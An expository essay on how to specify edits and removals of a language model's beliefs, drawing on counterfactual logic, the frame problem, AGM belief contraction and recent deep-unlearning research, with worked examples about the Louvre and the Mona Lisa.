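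If the museum had always been in Rome, history would have to depart from its actual course by 1793, when the museum opened. Italy did not become a single state until 1861, and Rome joined it only in 1870. A French Rome is not far-fetched, since Napoleon annexed the city in 1809 and held it until 1814. Lewis's ranking does not require "Rome is in Italy" to stay true through all that altered history. An editor who wants to keep modern borders is asking for approximate similarity in particular facts, which Lewis puts last.

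The editor can promote it, but only so far. If approximate similarity counted for a great deal, Nixon's button would fail again, and hardly anything would ever follow from an edit. (A correction avoids this particular problem. It doesn't ask what would have happened, so today's evidence about the map can stay fixed, like the evidence that somebody shot Kennedy.)

### Two objections

Lewis attributed the difference between past and future to a fact about our world rather than building it into his ranking. He thought a small miracle is enough to depart from actual history, but rejoining it would take an enormous one because every event leaves so many traces. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that this is false for many everyday processes.

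In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If we run the laws backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks and leaps into its shell. That reversed process needs vast numbers of molecules to move in exact coordination, so a slight change to a few molecules in the pan is enough to ruin it. If we run the laws backwards from the changed state, the egg has been sitting in the pan and Gretta never cracked it. Everything after 8:05 is still exactly as in the actual world, including her memory of cracking the egg. This world contains one small miracle and matches the entire actual future, so the ranking does not favor a world that matches the actual past.

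An editor can avoid this problem by stipulating the direction of time. Lewis himself describes a rule that does this. It keeps the actual past up to a short transition, makes the smallest change that makes the supposition true, and lets the actual laws run from there. He rejects it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as that kangaroos have no tails, and because it rules out time travel from the outset. Dorr (2006), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, adds that it doesn't explain why people use this concept and not its mirror image. These are serious faults in an account of what counterfactuals mean, but they matter much less to an editor who needs a workable rule for changing an AI's belief about where a museum is.

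Kroedel and Huber (2014), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, raise a more general problem. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking while meeting four modest conditions. Kroedel and Huber put worlds in place of the candidates and respects of similarity in place of the voters. The conditions then become:

- A world that is closer in every respect is closer overall.
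- The overall order of two worlds depends only on how the respects order those two.
- The rule works for every combination of orderings.
- No single respect always prevails.

On its most natural reading, Lewis's ranking breaks the last condition, because avoiding big miracles always prevails. Kroedel and Huber doubt that this could hold for counterfactuals in general. Their own solution is to replace orderings with numbers. Each respect *i* gives world *w* a distance *r*ᵢ(*w*) from the actual world, and the overall distance is a weighted sum:

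*r*(*w*) = *m*₁*r*₁(*w*) + … + *m*ₙ*r*ₙ(*w*) − MIN

MIN is the lowest total for any world, so subtracting it puts the closest world at 0. The Louvre example shows what the weights do. Score each repair by how many changes it makes to national borders, to the museum's contents, and to the locations on the original list (the Louvre's country and the *Mona Lisa*'s city):

| Repair | Borders | Contents | Locations | Total with weights 5, 3, 1 | Total with weights 5, 1, 2 |
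|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum and painting in Italy | 0 | 0 | 2 | **2** | 4 |
| Museum in Italy, painting in Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **3** |
| Rome French, painting in the museum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Rome French, painting in Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Counting failed because all four repairs tie at 2 when the weights are equal. The painting moves to Rome under the first set of weights and stays in Paris under the second. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right, but an editor who writes them down can reuse them for the next edit.

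Michael Morreau objects that some respects of similarity have no common scale. For example, if a person who resembles you gains a pound, we can't say how much closer to your temperature he must come to make up for it. Kroedel and Huber reply that this is ordinary vagueness, like the vagueness about how many hairs a man needs to not be bald. One degree clearly doesn't make up for a hundred kilograms, so rough comparisons are possible. Rough comparisons are enough for the table, because the first repair wins whenever borders and contents each weigh more than locations.

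### Ties

Sometimes no reasonable weights make one world the closest. An example is Hase and colleagues' edit making Obama and Trudeau compatriots. Worlds where both come from a third country are further away, because two nationalities would have to change instead of one. That leaves worlds where both are American or both are Canadian. Quine's older version of the puzzle uses two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* finds no good reason to rank either shared nationality as closer.

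Lewis accepts the tie. On his rule, "if they were compatriots, Obama would be Canadian" and "if they were compatriots, Obama would not be Canadian" are both false, because he might or might not be Canadian. But Lewis conceded that denying both sentences sounds like a contradiction.

Stalnaker's function always selects exactly one world, so one of the two sentences has to be true. In later work he explained the apparent tie as vagueness about which function is in use. Some acceptable functions make both men Canadian, and others make both American. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "He would be Canadian or he would not" is then true, although neither half is true by itself. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz note in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the principle behind Stalnaker's answer has recently become more popular because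 strong linguistic evidence appears to support it, but they question whether the evidence really does.

Both views give an editor the same lists. Whatever is true in every tied world goes on the must-change or must-stay list, and whatever differs between them goes on the open list. "Obama and Trudeau have the same nationality" must change from false to true, while the nationality of each man is open. The open entries still constrain each other, so a tester who accepts either nationality for each man separately would wrongly pass a model that makes Obama Canadian and Trudeau American.

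Lewis's ranking can also break ties on irrelevant grounds. Suppose an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots by birth. Trudeau was born ten years after Obama, so a world that changes Trudeau's birthplace matches actual history for longer, and the ranking therefore makes both men American. An editor who finds that arbitrary should leave open which country they share.

A related difficulty is that an edit stated as a comparison may have no closest world. The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. If an edit says only that it is taller than that, 331 metres is closer to the truth than 332, 330.5 is closer still, and so on without end. Stalnaker answers that very small differences usually don't matter, and that when they do, people shouldn't use such vague suppositions. The editor can avoid the problem by putting the exact height in the request.

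### Edits too large to trace

When there are ties, an editor can at least describe the rival worlds. That isn't possible with Hase and colleagues' example of a moon made of cheese. It is unclear, for instance, whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Lewis's ranking is little help, because its first priority is to avoid widespread violations of law, and an edit like this one may require them. One of his examples of a supposition that the simpler, time-based rule can't handle is "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance". Slocum and colleagues planted almost word for word the same false fact in a model.

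The editor can still choose where to stop tracing the edit's consequences and state that limit. Cheese is about a third as dense as moon rock, so a cheese moon of the same size would raise tides about a third as high. An editor who wants to leave the tides unchanged can specify a bigger moon or declare that the edit doesn't extend to physics. With the second option, anyone who calculates the tides will find a contradiction, but the lists stay short enough to write.

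Impossible edits such as "2 + 2 = 5" are even worse, because Stalnaker's function selects the absurd world for them. Every sentence is true in that world, so every answer counts as a consequence of the edit. Hase and colleagues accept that no one has to require a sensible revision in such cases.

### Causal models

Computer scientists often use a structural causal model instead of a notion of similarity. It consists of variables, a rule that computes each variable from its direct causes, and background terms for everything the model leaves out. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effects.

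To suppose that the Louvre is in Rome, an editor replaces the rule for the museum's city with the constant "Rome", which cuts the arrows coming into that variable. The editor keeps the background terms at their actual values and recomputes everything downstream. If the painting's location depends on the museum's, the painting moves too. The ministry's decision to keep the museum in Paris is upstream, so it stays the same. The cut plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. The editor can use the diagram to settle Goodman's question of what to hold fixed, but only if somebody has already drawn it correctly.

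Backtracking instead leaves every rule intact and changes the background until the rules place the museum in Rome. The ministry may have decided differently, and then whatever else follows from its decision also changes. This suits questions about what would have had to be different. But de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, point out that full backtracking lets every background term vary, including terms unrelated to the supposition.

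In their version, the modeller chooses which background terms may differ, and the rest keep their actual values. (They call the chosen set the "scope", which is different from the scope of an edit.) Suppose *e* stands for the terms that may vary and *ē* for the rest. The actual background *u* = (*e*, *ē*) then becomes *u*\* = (*e*\*, *ē*), and a probability distribution *K*(*e*\* | *u*) determines how plausible each new value is. Observational data generally can't settle *K*, so the modeller has to choose it, much as Kroedel and Huber's editor has to choose weights.

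Letting too few terms vary can make it impossible for the supposition to come true. If only the weather may vary, no permitted change puts the Louvre in Rome, and the question has no answer. Letting more terms vary never creates this problem, as long as the wider distribution still permits the old changes. An editor can therefore start with very few terms and add more until some permitted change puts the Louvre in Rome.

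Causal models fit geography and definitions less well, because these have no causal order. Being in Paris doesn't cause the Louvre to be in France. An editor can still draw the arrows as if it did, and compute the museum's country from its city and a map of which cities belong to which countries. Setting the city to Rome then leaves the map unchanged and gives Italy as the country. Most people want that answer, but it depends on the direction in which the editor drew the arrows.

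The edit "the Louvre is in Italy" requires the editor to reason backwards, from the museum's country to its city. Setting the country directly and cutting its incoming arrows leaves the museum in Paris, Paris in France and the museum in Italy, which is impossible. Restricted backtracking avoids this by letting the museum's city vary while holding fixed which country each city is in. "The Louvre is in Paris" then has to change, and the choice of Italian city goes on the open list.

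## Third step: set a default for everything the edit does not mention

The editor holds fixed only the beliefs used as premises. The model also has beliefs about the boiling point of water, the population of Poland and millions of other things that nobody will think about while writing an edit about the Louvre. The obvious default is to leave these beliefs unchanged, but AI researchers needed about twenty years to find versions of that rule that work reliably, even in small formal systems.

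### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into the difficulty while trying to prove that one person can phone another. The caller has a telephone and a phone book, and the other person is at home. The caller looks up the number and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the two would end up in conversation until they added two assumptions: that the caller still has the telephone after looking up the number, and that the other person is still at home. They observed that *n* actions and *m* fluents (their term for facts that can vary from one situation to another) might require *mn* such assumptions.

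This is the frame problem of stating what a change leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. Murray Shanahan gives a smaller example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. One axiom gives an object a new colour when somebody paints it, and another gives it a new position when somebody moves it. If somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the axioms imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is blue, since neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. A further axiom has to rule that out, and another has to rule out that painting an object moves it.

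These additions are called frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that *A* actions and *F* fluents require about 2 × *A* × *F* of them, because both true and false facts have to stay as they are. They list the election of a new prime minister of Canada as one of the events that do not change an object's colour.

### The same arithmetic for edits

In model editing, the edit takes the place of the action. The RippleEdits benchmark uses 54 relations, such as mother, sibling and capital. For each relation, someone has to decide which of the other 53 may change when it does, for a total of 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs. The order matters because changing a person's mother also changes their aunts, but they can gain an aunt without changing mothers. At a minute per pair, these decisions would take about 48 hours, and they cover only the relations, not individual entities such as people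 or museums.

That count is too low for the Louvre example, because the *Mona Lisa*'s city depends on the Louvre's city, and both are the same relation applied to different subjects. Pairing each relation with itself as well brings the total to 54 × 54 = 2,916. Some pairs also have no single answer, since moving a museum to another city usually moves its paintings, but moving a company's headquarters doesn't move its shops.

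Most of the pairs are surely independent. A default would let the editor list only the exceptions.

### Letting unlisted facts persist

McCarthy and Hayes themselves suggested describing an action by the fluents it changes and presuming that all the others stay the same. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built this rule into STRIPS, a planning program, in 1971. Each action in STRIPS has a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and the program carries over everything else. For the Louvre edit, the delete list would contain "the Louvre is in Paris" and the add list "the Louvre is in Rome". The goal quoted earlier from *KnowledgeDebugger*, to encode a new triple without changing the model's other knowledge, is the STRIPS rule applied to a language model.

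The rule fails when an action has effects that nobody listed. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of carrying a plate of turkey from the kitchen to the table. If the description of the action mentions only the plate, the updated description of the world still puts the turkey in the kitchen. Researchers call this the ramification problem. It also affects the *Mona Lisa* example, because a STRIPS-style edit that moves the museum to Rome leaves the painting listed as both in the museum and in Paris.

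A general constraint is a better repair than adding the turkey to the list, because a fork may be lying on the plate next time, and the lists would grow without limit. One such constraint is the earlier assumption that a thing's contents are wherever the thing is. Since that assumption also allows the painting to leave the museum and stay in Paris, the editor has to give it a direction, so that the container's location determines the location of its contents. Someone who held "the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre" fixed in the second step has done this for one painting, but still needs a rule for the rest of the collection.

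### Minimising change

Another approach is to replace the lists with a logic that selects the outcome with the fewest changes. Under the rule "things stay the same unless there is evidence that they don't", new evidence can always remove an earlier conclusion. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Around 1980, researchers developed nonmonotonic logics that can. In McCarthy's version, an event that stops a fact from being true is "abnormal" with respect to that fact, and the logic rules out outcomes with unnecessary abnormalities.

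Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this goes wrong in a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. There are four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. Shooting a loaded gun leaves the person dead, and is abnormal with respect to their being alive.
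4. A fact that is true before an event is true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

In symbols, the fourth axiom is

*T*(*f*, *s*) ∧ ¬*AB*(*f*, *e*, *s*) → *T*(*f*, *RESULT*(*e*, *s*))

where *T*(*f*, *s*) means that fact *f* is true in situation *s*, *AB* means "abnormal", and *RESULT*(*e*, *s*) is the situation after event *e*.

Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected outcome. Loading is normal, so the person is still alive afterwards. Waiting is normal, so the gun is still loaded. The shot then kills the person, which is the only abnormality.

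Reasoning backwards gives a different one. If the shot is normal, the person survives it, so by the third axiom the gun was not loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so by the fourth axiom the wait must have been abnormal and unloaded the gun. Again there is only one abnormality.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
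| Expected outcome | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unexpected outcome | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

Every outcome includes an abnormality, because if the wait is normal, the gun stays loaded and the shot is abnormal. Neither outcome's abnormality is part of the other's, so both count as minimal. The logic supports only what holds in both, which is that the person ends up dead or alive. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in a second nonmonotonic logic and found that a third has the problem too. The problem became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university.

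Hanks and McDermott discuss Yoav Shoham's repair, which prefers outcomes whose abnormalities come as late as possible. This rules out the mysterious unloading, because it would happen during the wait, before the shot. The preference resembles Lewis's second priority, which favours worlds that match actual history for longest. Hanks and McDermott concede that it isn't always right, since if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Their larger complaint is that the answer now depends entirely on this preference. "Minimise change" was meant to be a general rule that needed no knowledge of the problem, but someone has to choose, on other grounds, the right kind of minimum for each kind of problem.

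Shoham's preference can't determine where the *Mona Lisa* goes, for much the same reason that Lewis's ranking couldn't. The abnormality comes at the same moment whether the painting moves or stays behind.

### Successor-state axioms

The most widely used solution starts from the facts instead of the actions. For each fact, it states everything that could make it true and everything that could make it false. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* credits Andrew Haas with an early form of the idea in 1987: if a robot was holding something and no longer is, it must have put the thing down. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed this into what he called a "simple solution (sometimes)". As Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, writes it, each fluent *F* gets one successor-state axiom:

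*F*(*x*, *Do*(*a*, *s*)) ≡ γ⁺(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ [*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*, *s*)]

Here *Do*(*a*, *s*) is the situation after action *a*, γ⁺ describes every way for *F* to become true, and γ⁻ describes every way for it to become false. So *F* is true after the action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. If neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻ holds, *F* keeps its previous truth value, and nobody has to write a frame axiom.

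Thielscher's example is a small murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. He had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the poison must have been in the milk. A formal version of this reasoning needs the dull fact that the aunt was still alive after the milk went in. The axiom for being alive supplies it:

*Alive*(*x*, *Do*(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *Alive*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬∃*y* [*a* = *Drink*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *Poisoned*(*y*, *s*)]

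The only way to die in this story is to drink something poisoned, and pouring milk isn't drinking. The method also gives the expected answer for the Yale shooting. If only unloading can unload the gun, it stays loaded during the wait.

An editor can write the same kind of rule for the *Mona Lisa*. After an edit, the painting is in city *c* exactly when

- the edit moves the painting, or the museum that holds it, to *c*, or
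- the painting was already in *c*, and the edit moves neither of them somewhere else.

The first condition includes the indirect effect that the STRIPS rule missed, and the choice that the painting travels with the museum is now explicit. The rule also works for later edits, because a successor-state axiom records every kind of edit that could affect a belief. A must-change list covers only one edit, so the editor has to write a new list for the next. Someone who plans hundreds of edits to the same kinds of facts will probably save work by writing the axioms.

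The solution depends on a complete list of causes. If damp can also disable a gun but nobody listed it, the axiom gives the wrong answer with no warning. Thielscher also distinguishes the effort of writing down what stays the same from that of computing it. Successor-state axioms remove the writing, but a program may still have to carry each fact through every intermediate step, one at a time. His own method carries over all the unchanged facts together.

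Later systems cover harder cases. Shanahan's event calculus, for instance, handles indirect effects, actions with uncertain outcomes, simultaneous actions and continuous change. In the encyclopedia he calls the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

### The problem of relevance

Philosophers later used the name "frame problem" for something broader. Dennett introduces it with three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew the bomb was there but failed to work out that moving the wagon would bring the bomb along.

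The designers therefore build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore until its bomb goes off too. Dennett concludes that an intelligent system has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it.

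Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could ever establish that it had finished revising its beliefs. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought it very hard because, in his view, any fact might turn out to be relevant to any other, so no boundary drawn in advance is safe. Hubert Dreyfus added that judging relevance leads to a regress, because what is relevant depends on the context, and recognising the context already requires picking out its relevant features.

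One reply is that people manage without a perfect answer. Novice chess players overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, and a robot could be allowed the same failing. Fodor answered that this excuses the robot's mistakes but does not explain where to draw the line. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original technical problem. Shanahan accepts that there are two problems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the logical problem as no longer a serious obstacle, but thinks the problem of relevance still threatens the view that the mind works by drawing inferences from stored sentences.

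An editor can take a week over the lists, but still faces Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop, because a week's work doesn't show that the must-change list is complete. In considering tests of distant facts, Cohen and colleagues expect a change to France's capital to leave Poland's population unchanged, but say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. In practice, the default has to cover everything beyond the point where the editor stops tracing consequences.

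Fodor raised a separate doubt about the default: whether most facts stay the same depends on which facts one counts. Persistence seems reasonable because most things don't change when something happens. But Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe.

Ordinary facts can raise the same problem as fridgeons. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome makes it false that the tower is in the same city as the Louvre, or any other building in Paris, and true that it is in the same city as every building in Rome. If everything the edit does not mention stayed the same by default, all the old answers would wrongly be kept. The editor has to decide which facts are basic, such as each building's own city, and apply the default only to those. Comparisons between buildings should then be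 worked out from the basic facts.

### Why weights need more than a rule

In a symbolic system, persistence requires no further work once someone has written the rule. Changing one row of a database leaves the others unchanged. A language model has no separate rows, because the same weights help produce many different answers.

ROME shows how this happens. Its correction to the weight matrix *W* has the form *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors, so the output for any key *k* becomes

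(*W* + *uv*ᵀ)*k* = *Wk* + (*v* · *k*)*u*

The number *v* · *k* is zero only if *k* is at right angles to *v*. For every other key, the output moves at least slightly in the direction *u*, even if the key has nothing to do with museums. Most of these movements are too small to change an answer, but some are large enough to do so. *SUIT (2025)* tested 100 edits to well-known subjects and found that AlphaEdit scored 60% and MEMIT 22% on related facts that should have stayed the same.

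*Semantic Bayesian World Models (2026)* draws a stronger conclusion, that beliefs stored as statistical associations between strings cannot be isolated and updated one at a time. The paper supports this with argument rather than experiment, and the claim goes too far, because edits often take effect while neighbouring answers stay the same. The editor needs only the weaker claim that when isolation does occur, no rule in the model guarantees it.

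Putting the edit in the prompt instead of the weights doesn't supply a rule of persistence either. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) gave three models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, descriptions of a situation and a series of actions, and asked what was true at the end. These models are now old, but their mistakes closely match the classical problems. In some answers, an action wrongly changed the state of an unrelated object. Other answers missed an indirect effect, such as a block becoming clear when the block on top of it is lifted off.

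To fix this, Wu and Liu had the model write out the complete state after each action, in a separate call. In one set of puzzles, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions rose from 52% to 100%. But in another set, GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole state fell from 80% to 53%. Those puzzles describe every connection between locations, and Wu and Liu suspect that the long descriptions made it harder for the model to pick out what mattered. Copying every unchanged fact from one step to the next is an inefficient way to make facts persist.

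### Choosing a default

A specification for a language model therefore has to state its default, and the editor then has to train and test for it. There are three obvious candidates:

| Default for unlisted beliefs | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | The Louvre is in France | The Louvre's yearly number of visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all stay | stays | stays, which contradicts the edit | stays |
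| They are all open | open, so the model may forget it | open | open |
| They stay unless the edit and the held-fixed beliefs imply otherwise | stays | changes to Italy | stays |

The first is the STRIPS rule. The second is too lenient, since a model that lost most of its knowledge of Paris would still meet the specification. The third is the best general choice, but it is too strict about visitor numbers. The edit doesn't imply a particular new figure, so the default keeps the old one, even though a museum in another country is unlikely to attract exactly the same number of visitors. The editor has to add such beliefs to the open list by hand.

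The default is also easier to justify when an edit records a change in the world than when it corrects an error. If the Louvre moved to Rome last year, other things stay the same because one move doesn't affect much else. If it has always been in Rome, the books that were wrong about it may also be wrong about the museum next door, so the model's other beliefs may not be trustworthy. An editor making a correction should therefore say whether the error casts doubt on anything else from the same sources.

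The third default relies on someone having correctly recorded what implies what, and it will pass on any mistake. Cohen and colleagues wrote their table of dependent relations by hand. They describe a rule that assigns a person the same mother as their sibling, but they also give the mother of the musician Prince as an example of a fact that should not change when an edit gives him a new sibling.

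## Removing a belief without putting another in its place

The edits discussed so far replace one belief with another, but sometimes an editor only wants to remove a belief. Under European data protection law, a person may demand that a company remove information about who her children are from its model. A publisher may object to what a model has memorised from a novel. Researchers call this kind of removal "machine unlearning".

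The default from the previous step doesn't help here, because a deletion adds no new premise that could imply a change elsewhere. Suppose an editor deletes only the belief that the Louvre is in France. The model still believes that the Louvre is in Paris and that Paris is in France, so anyone who asks it about both can infer the deleted belief. The editor has to find the beliefs that support the unwanted one and decide which of them to remove.

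### Contraction

Logicians call it contraction when an agent gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. In AGM, the theory of revision described earlier, *K* ÷ *p* is what remains of the belief set *K* after the agent gives up *p*. Revision contains a contraction, because the agent first gives up ¬*p* and then adds *p*:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

So every edit that contradicts an old belief involves a removal too.

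As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, AGM avoids needless losses by starting from the maximal subsets of *K* that don't imply *p*. A subset is maximal if putting back any other old belief would make it imply *p* again. These subsets are called remainders, and *K* ⊥ *p* stands for all of them together. A selection function γ picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the agent retains whatever they have in common:

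*K* ÷ *p* = ⋂ γ(*K* ⊥ *p*)

The list of six beliefs about the Louvre has three remainders for "the Louvre is in France". One argument for that belief is that the Louvre is in Paris, which is in France. A less obvious argument uses the location of the *Mona Lisa*. If the painting is in the Louvre and also in Paris, the Louvre must be in Paris (assuming it is in some city), and therefore in France.

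| Given up along with "the Louvre is in France" | Kept along with "Rome is in Italy" |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | The Louvre is in Paris; the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre; the *Mona Lisa* is in Paris |
| The Louvre is in Paris; the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre | Paris is in France; the *Mona Lisa* is in Paris |
| The Louvre is in Paris; the *Mona Lisa* is in Paris | Paris is in France; the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre |

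The first row loses the fewest beliefs, but choosing it would leave the model unsure which country Paris is in. Selecting all three rows to avoid choosing between them is worse, since the only belief they share is "Rome is in Italy". Selecting the last two rows keeps that belief and "Paris is in France", and leaves open where the museum and the painting are.

### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains more than a single fact does, so the fact should usually go first.

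If *p* implies *q*, the ranking can't make *p* more entrenched than *q*, because an agent who gives up *q* has to give up *p* too. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. So "the Louvre is in Paris" and "Paris is in France" can't both be more entrenched than "the Louvre is in France", which they jointly imply. If "Paris is in France" is more entrenched than "the Louvre is in France", an agent that gives up the latter keeps "Paris is in France" and has to give up "the Louvre is in Paris".

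That seems right, because beliefs about every building and resident of Paris depend on which country the city is in. But someone still has to supply the ranking, as with AGM revision.

### Recovery

The most disputed AGM postulate is recovery:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

Recovery means that an agent who gives up *p* and later regains it also regains every other belief she lost with it. This is plausible for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there. The encyclopedia gives a case where Recovery fails. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells him that she did have a child. Under Recovery, he would again believe that she had a son and a daughter.

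This happens because, under logical closure, the reader's original beliefs include everything they imply, such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional gives no support to the belief that she had a child, so contraction keeps it. As soon as the reader believes again that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son.

Recovery would be a serious fault for an editor removing private information. Suppose the editor removes an AI's belief that a certain woman is ill, and with it the belief that she has diabetes. If recovery held, a user who mentioned that she was ill would restore the AI's belief that she has diabetes.

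Logicians have not found a satisfactory way to drop recovery while keeping belief sets closed. One attempt, severe withdrawal, has an odd result. If a scholar believes both "my car is outside" and "Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*", there is at least one of the two that she cannot give up without also giving up the other.

A simpler solution is to work with a belief base, a list of the beliefs an agent holds independently, without all their consequences. The conditional about Cleopatra is not on that list, so it disappears when the belief supporting it is removed. The result depends on what the list contains. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the belief about Smith independently, while Bob infers it from his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only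 if her party backs it. When they learn that the party won't back it, Abe still expects her to vote for the subsidy and Bob doesn't. A list of triples doesn't show whether a model is more like Abe or Bob.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, brought this problem to language models. In their example, the fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. A rule connects them:

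(*X*, husband, *Z*) ∧ (*Y*, father, *Z*) → (*X*, child, *Y*)

The rule ignores stepchildren, but it gives an attacker a good guess.

Let *K* now be the facts the model holds, *R* the rules, and Ω(*K*, *R*) everything that follows from them. A method that removes the facts *U* deeply unlearns the target *k* if *k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*). *U* is a minimal deep unlearning set if removing all of it achieves this but removing only part of it would not. The facts left after removing a minimal set form a remainder in AGM's sense, so choosing among minimal sets is the same problem as choosing among the rows of the Louvre table.

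Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing *U* with whichever minimal set *U*\* it covers best:

recall = max<sub>*U*\*</sub> |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|

accuracy = |(*K* \ *U*\*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U*\*|

Recall is the share of necessary deletions that the method made, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it left intact. If the three facts about Camila's family were the only ones in the model, there would be two minimal sets. One would contain the target and the marriage, and the other would contain the target and the fact about Wyatt's father. Deleting only the target would give a recall of one half.

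Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about families. They trained four models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. Removing a single fact could require more than ten deletions. Finding the best-fitting minimal set of deletions exactly can be computationally infeasible, so they used a randomised search. It found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts.

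None of the four unlearning methods tested reached 80% on both measures. The best, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted answer less likely. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it preserved an average of 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 80%. The damage was mostly to facts closely related to the target. On both Llama models, about 60% of the family facts survived, compared with more than 80% of the biographical ones. Losing about a fifth of the other facts is a lot of damage for one deletion, though these models are small and old, and the larger ones did better.

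The scoring doesn't specify which supporting facts a method should delete. A method gets full marks whether it makes the model forget Camila's marriage or who Wyatt's father is, though Camila might accept one of these losses and object strongly to the other. The editor can narrow the choice by putting some of the supporting facts on the must-stay list and computing recall only over minimal sets that avoid them. If no such set exists, the must-stay facts imply the target by themselves, and the editor has to drop either the request or one of those facts.

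Strict rules also miss looser evidence. A model that can no longer name the person who runs a company may still name the person who signs its executive decisions. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore collected the related facts that a model retained after unlearning, along with its confidence in each. They then used a second language model to rate how strongly those facts supported the target. In most settings they tested, counting this evidence lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20%. One model seemed unable to recall which architecture firm designed Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner.

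### Cutting every path at the lowest cost

A method published in September 2026 chooses the supporting facts automatically. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat the model's knowledge as a network in which people and things are points and facts are the links between them. Their method has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from the target's subject, it asks the model for related facts, then asks about the names in the answers, until chains of facts reach the target's object. It also reads possible names from the model's internal layers, to find connections missing from the answers.
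2. **Select.** A language model checks whether each chain really supports the target. Multiple-choice questions measure the original model's confidence in each fact, and chains that contain a fact it doesn't hold confidently enough drop out.
3. **Sever.** A minimum-cut algorithm finds the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost. The cost of each fact is the model's confidence in it.

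In symbols, the chosen cut is

*C*\* ∈ argmin<sub>*C*</sub> Σ<sub>*t* ∈ *C*</sub> *u*(*t*)

where *C* ranges over the sets that break every chain and *u*(*t*) is the confidence in fact *t*. An ordinary unlearning method then trains the model to forget the target and the facts in the cut.

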